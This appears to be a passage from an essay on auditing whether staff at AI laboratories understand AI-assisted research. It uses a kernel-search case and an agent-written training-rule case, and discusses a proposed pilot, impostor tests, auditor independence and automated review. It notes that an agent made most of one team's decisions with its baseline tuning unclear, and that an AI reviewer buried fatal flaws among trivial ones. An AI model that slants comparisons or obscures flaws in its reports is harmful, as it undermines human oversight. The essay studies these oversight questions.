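Suppose auditors examine two contributions. For the first, a team used a narrow optimizer to find a faster kernel for training models. The engineers wrote the evaluator, closed several loopholes and tested the winning kernel on input sizes the search had never used, but none of them has read its code. For the second, a team asked an agent to find a better training rule. The agent reported that its rule improved accuracy by 1 percentage point over AdamW, and the team read the agent's paper, reran the main experiment and approved the result.

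| Auditor's question | Kernel team | Training-rule team |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It matches the PyTorch reference within a stated tolerance | They can write the rule out, because it is short |
| How do you know it is better? | They timed it on new input sizes | They know the scores, but not how carefully the agent tuned AdamW |
| Why does it work? | They don't know | They can only repeat the agent's explanation |
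| Where will it fail? | They know which sizes and ranges of numbers they tested | They know which datasets the agent used, but not why it chose them |
| How would you change it? | They would run the search again | They could adjust the settings, but can't predict the effect |
| What did you reject, and why? | The evaluator rejected kernels that were slower or wrong | They would have to read the agent's log |

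The kernel team does well on process, because its members made the decisions themselves. But to pass on implementation, a team must be able to explain why its code works, and the exception for neural networks doesn't cover kernels. Under a strict reading of the criteria, this team would fail. Failing it would be excessive if engineers could replace the kernel within a day, especially if the kernel had a formal proof. The auditors could then reasonably question the team about the reference, the tests and the fallback rather than the code. But this kernel is for training, where its errors would end up in the model's weights, so it is fair to insist that somebody read it before it is used.

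The training-rule team fails on process. Under the criteria, a team fails if it can't explain how it arrived at a key finding or decision, and the agent made most of the decisions. To fix this, someone on the team could read the log, tune AdamW as carefully as the new rule, and find out which ideas the agent dropped.

Keeping track during the work would have been easier. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and recommends that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work. If a member of the team had written a sentence each time the agent abandoned an idea, the auditors could see what people knew at the time. The record would be much less useful if the agent wrote it, because the team could approve it without reading it.

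A team can also pass an audit with a bad finding, so an audit can't replace scientific review. Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures, as long as the team understands what it did. In another of their fictional cases, an engineer leaves an odd test run out of a report and admits there was no good reason for it, but still passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Kirgis and colleagues had two papers by agents graded, and the original authors rejected both. By Bodkin and colleagues' standard, a team that could fully explain either paper would pass.

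A failed audit could also help show whether the team had too much to read, nobody could explain the artifact, or an agent had made the team's choices. Auditors would only have to record what fixed the problem, such as a day with the code, weeks of a specialist's time, or a return to the agent's log. Bodkin and colleagues already want auditors to report how long remediation takes.

### Nobody has tried it yet

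Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audit has no track record and that the grading criteria need refining. They propose a pilot in which two outside auditors, who could not stop a release, conduct 22 audits over about three months. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of the laboratory's. The auditors would grade each team separately, and their ratings should agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

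Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the grades were right. If the auditors found few gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might be bad at noticing when they don't. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't show which was true. A laboratory could test the auditors by mixing in impostors, engineers who know a contribution only from an AI-written summary. The auditors would question them and the real teams without knowing which was which. The share of impostors they failed would give a rough estimate of *r*, which was only assumed to be 60 per cent.

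A limited search of news up to early December 2026 found no laboratory that had adopted or piloted such a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Both companies are also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for this certification check a company's management processes, not its employees' knowledge.

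In the United States, nuclear reactor operators and pilots must pass examinations before they can work. But scientists understand the principles behind reactors and aircraft far better than they understand large AI models, so it is easier to decide what an operator or pilot should know.

### Cramming, and auditors who rely on AI

A team could start studying as soon as it hears about the audit. Short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work make this harder. Cramming teaches the team more about its own contribution, but it also means the audited contributions no longer represent the others, which nobody has crammed for. If the possibility of an audit led people to keep up with all their work, the laboratory would gain more from that than from the grades. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent, but that is still a guess.

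Auditors must handle as much AI output as the people they examine. Bodkin and colleagues let them use AI to find and study material, as long as they can justify their grades from their own understanding. A review board would watch for auditors who rely on AI too much. Such reliance is most dangerous if the auditors prepare with the same model that wrote the code. Its summary might repeat the mistaken claim that unfinished runs are left out of the ranking, and the auditors would then accept the team leader's wrong answer. They can reduce this risk by choosing part of each contribution and reading it without AI.

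Auditors also have to be free to publish bad news. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR hopes to limit such rights to the redaction of sensitive details. Anthropic published a newer risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the newer report but had not.

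Competition adds to the pressure. A large company can easily spare 150 hours of staff time, but it may lose customers if it pauses a release. If its rivals don't hold audits, it will be tempted to choose friendly auditors or lower the pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a law requiring audits at every leading laboratory, by auditors the companies don't choose. They also hope that companies will compete on safety, and cite the promises about outside evaluators as a sign of this. But those promises don't commit a company to stopping a release because its staff failed an examination.

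### If automated review becomes good enough

Some researchers and a startup called Recursive want to automate AI research completely. If an automated reviewer catches more errors than people do, asking people to understand the work may seem like a waste of time. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* compares this with chess, where players trust programs whose best moves they often can't explain. Doctors likewise prescribe the diabetes drug metformin without fully understanding how it works.

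In both examples, people have strong evidence from results. Chess programs win games, and researchers tested metformin in clinical trials. A kernel that passes demanding tests has similar support. But there may be no such test for a claim about why a model behaves as it does. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer buried the fatal flaws in the agents' papers among trivial ones.

Like Bainbridge, Lin and colleagues warn that better automation leaves people less prepared for the failures that remain. This is a good argument only if people would handle those failures better than another AI system would, which may not stay true. Bodkin and colleagues say people should have to understand the work until those who want to remove them make a strong case that automated review is safe enough. They point out that even Recursive regards safety as an unsolved research problem.

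People also need to understand what is built for reasons beyond catching errors. Willison (2026) reports a talk by Geoffrey Litt, who argued that programmers must understand code well enough to keep taking part in its development. For example, a perfect reviewer could confirm that a program sorts customers by surname, but to realise that customers would be easier to find by company, someone has to know how people use the list and what else the program could do with it.

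This kind of understanding doesn't require reading every line of code. If an automated reviewer keeps finding nearly all the faults that people plant, auditors could reasonably spend less of the examination on the code and more on what the program is for, what evidence supports it and which faults the reviewer tends to miss.
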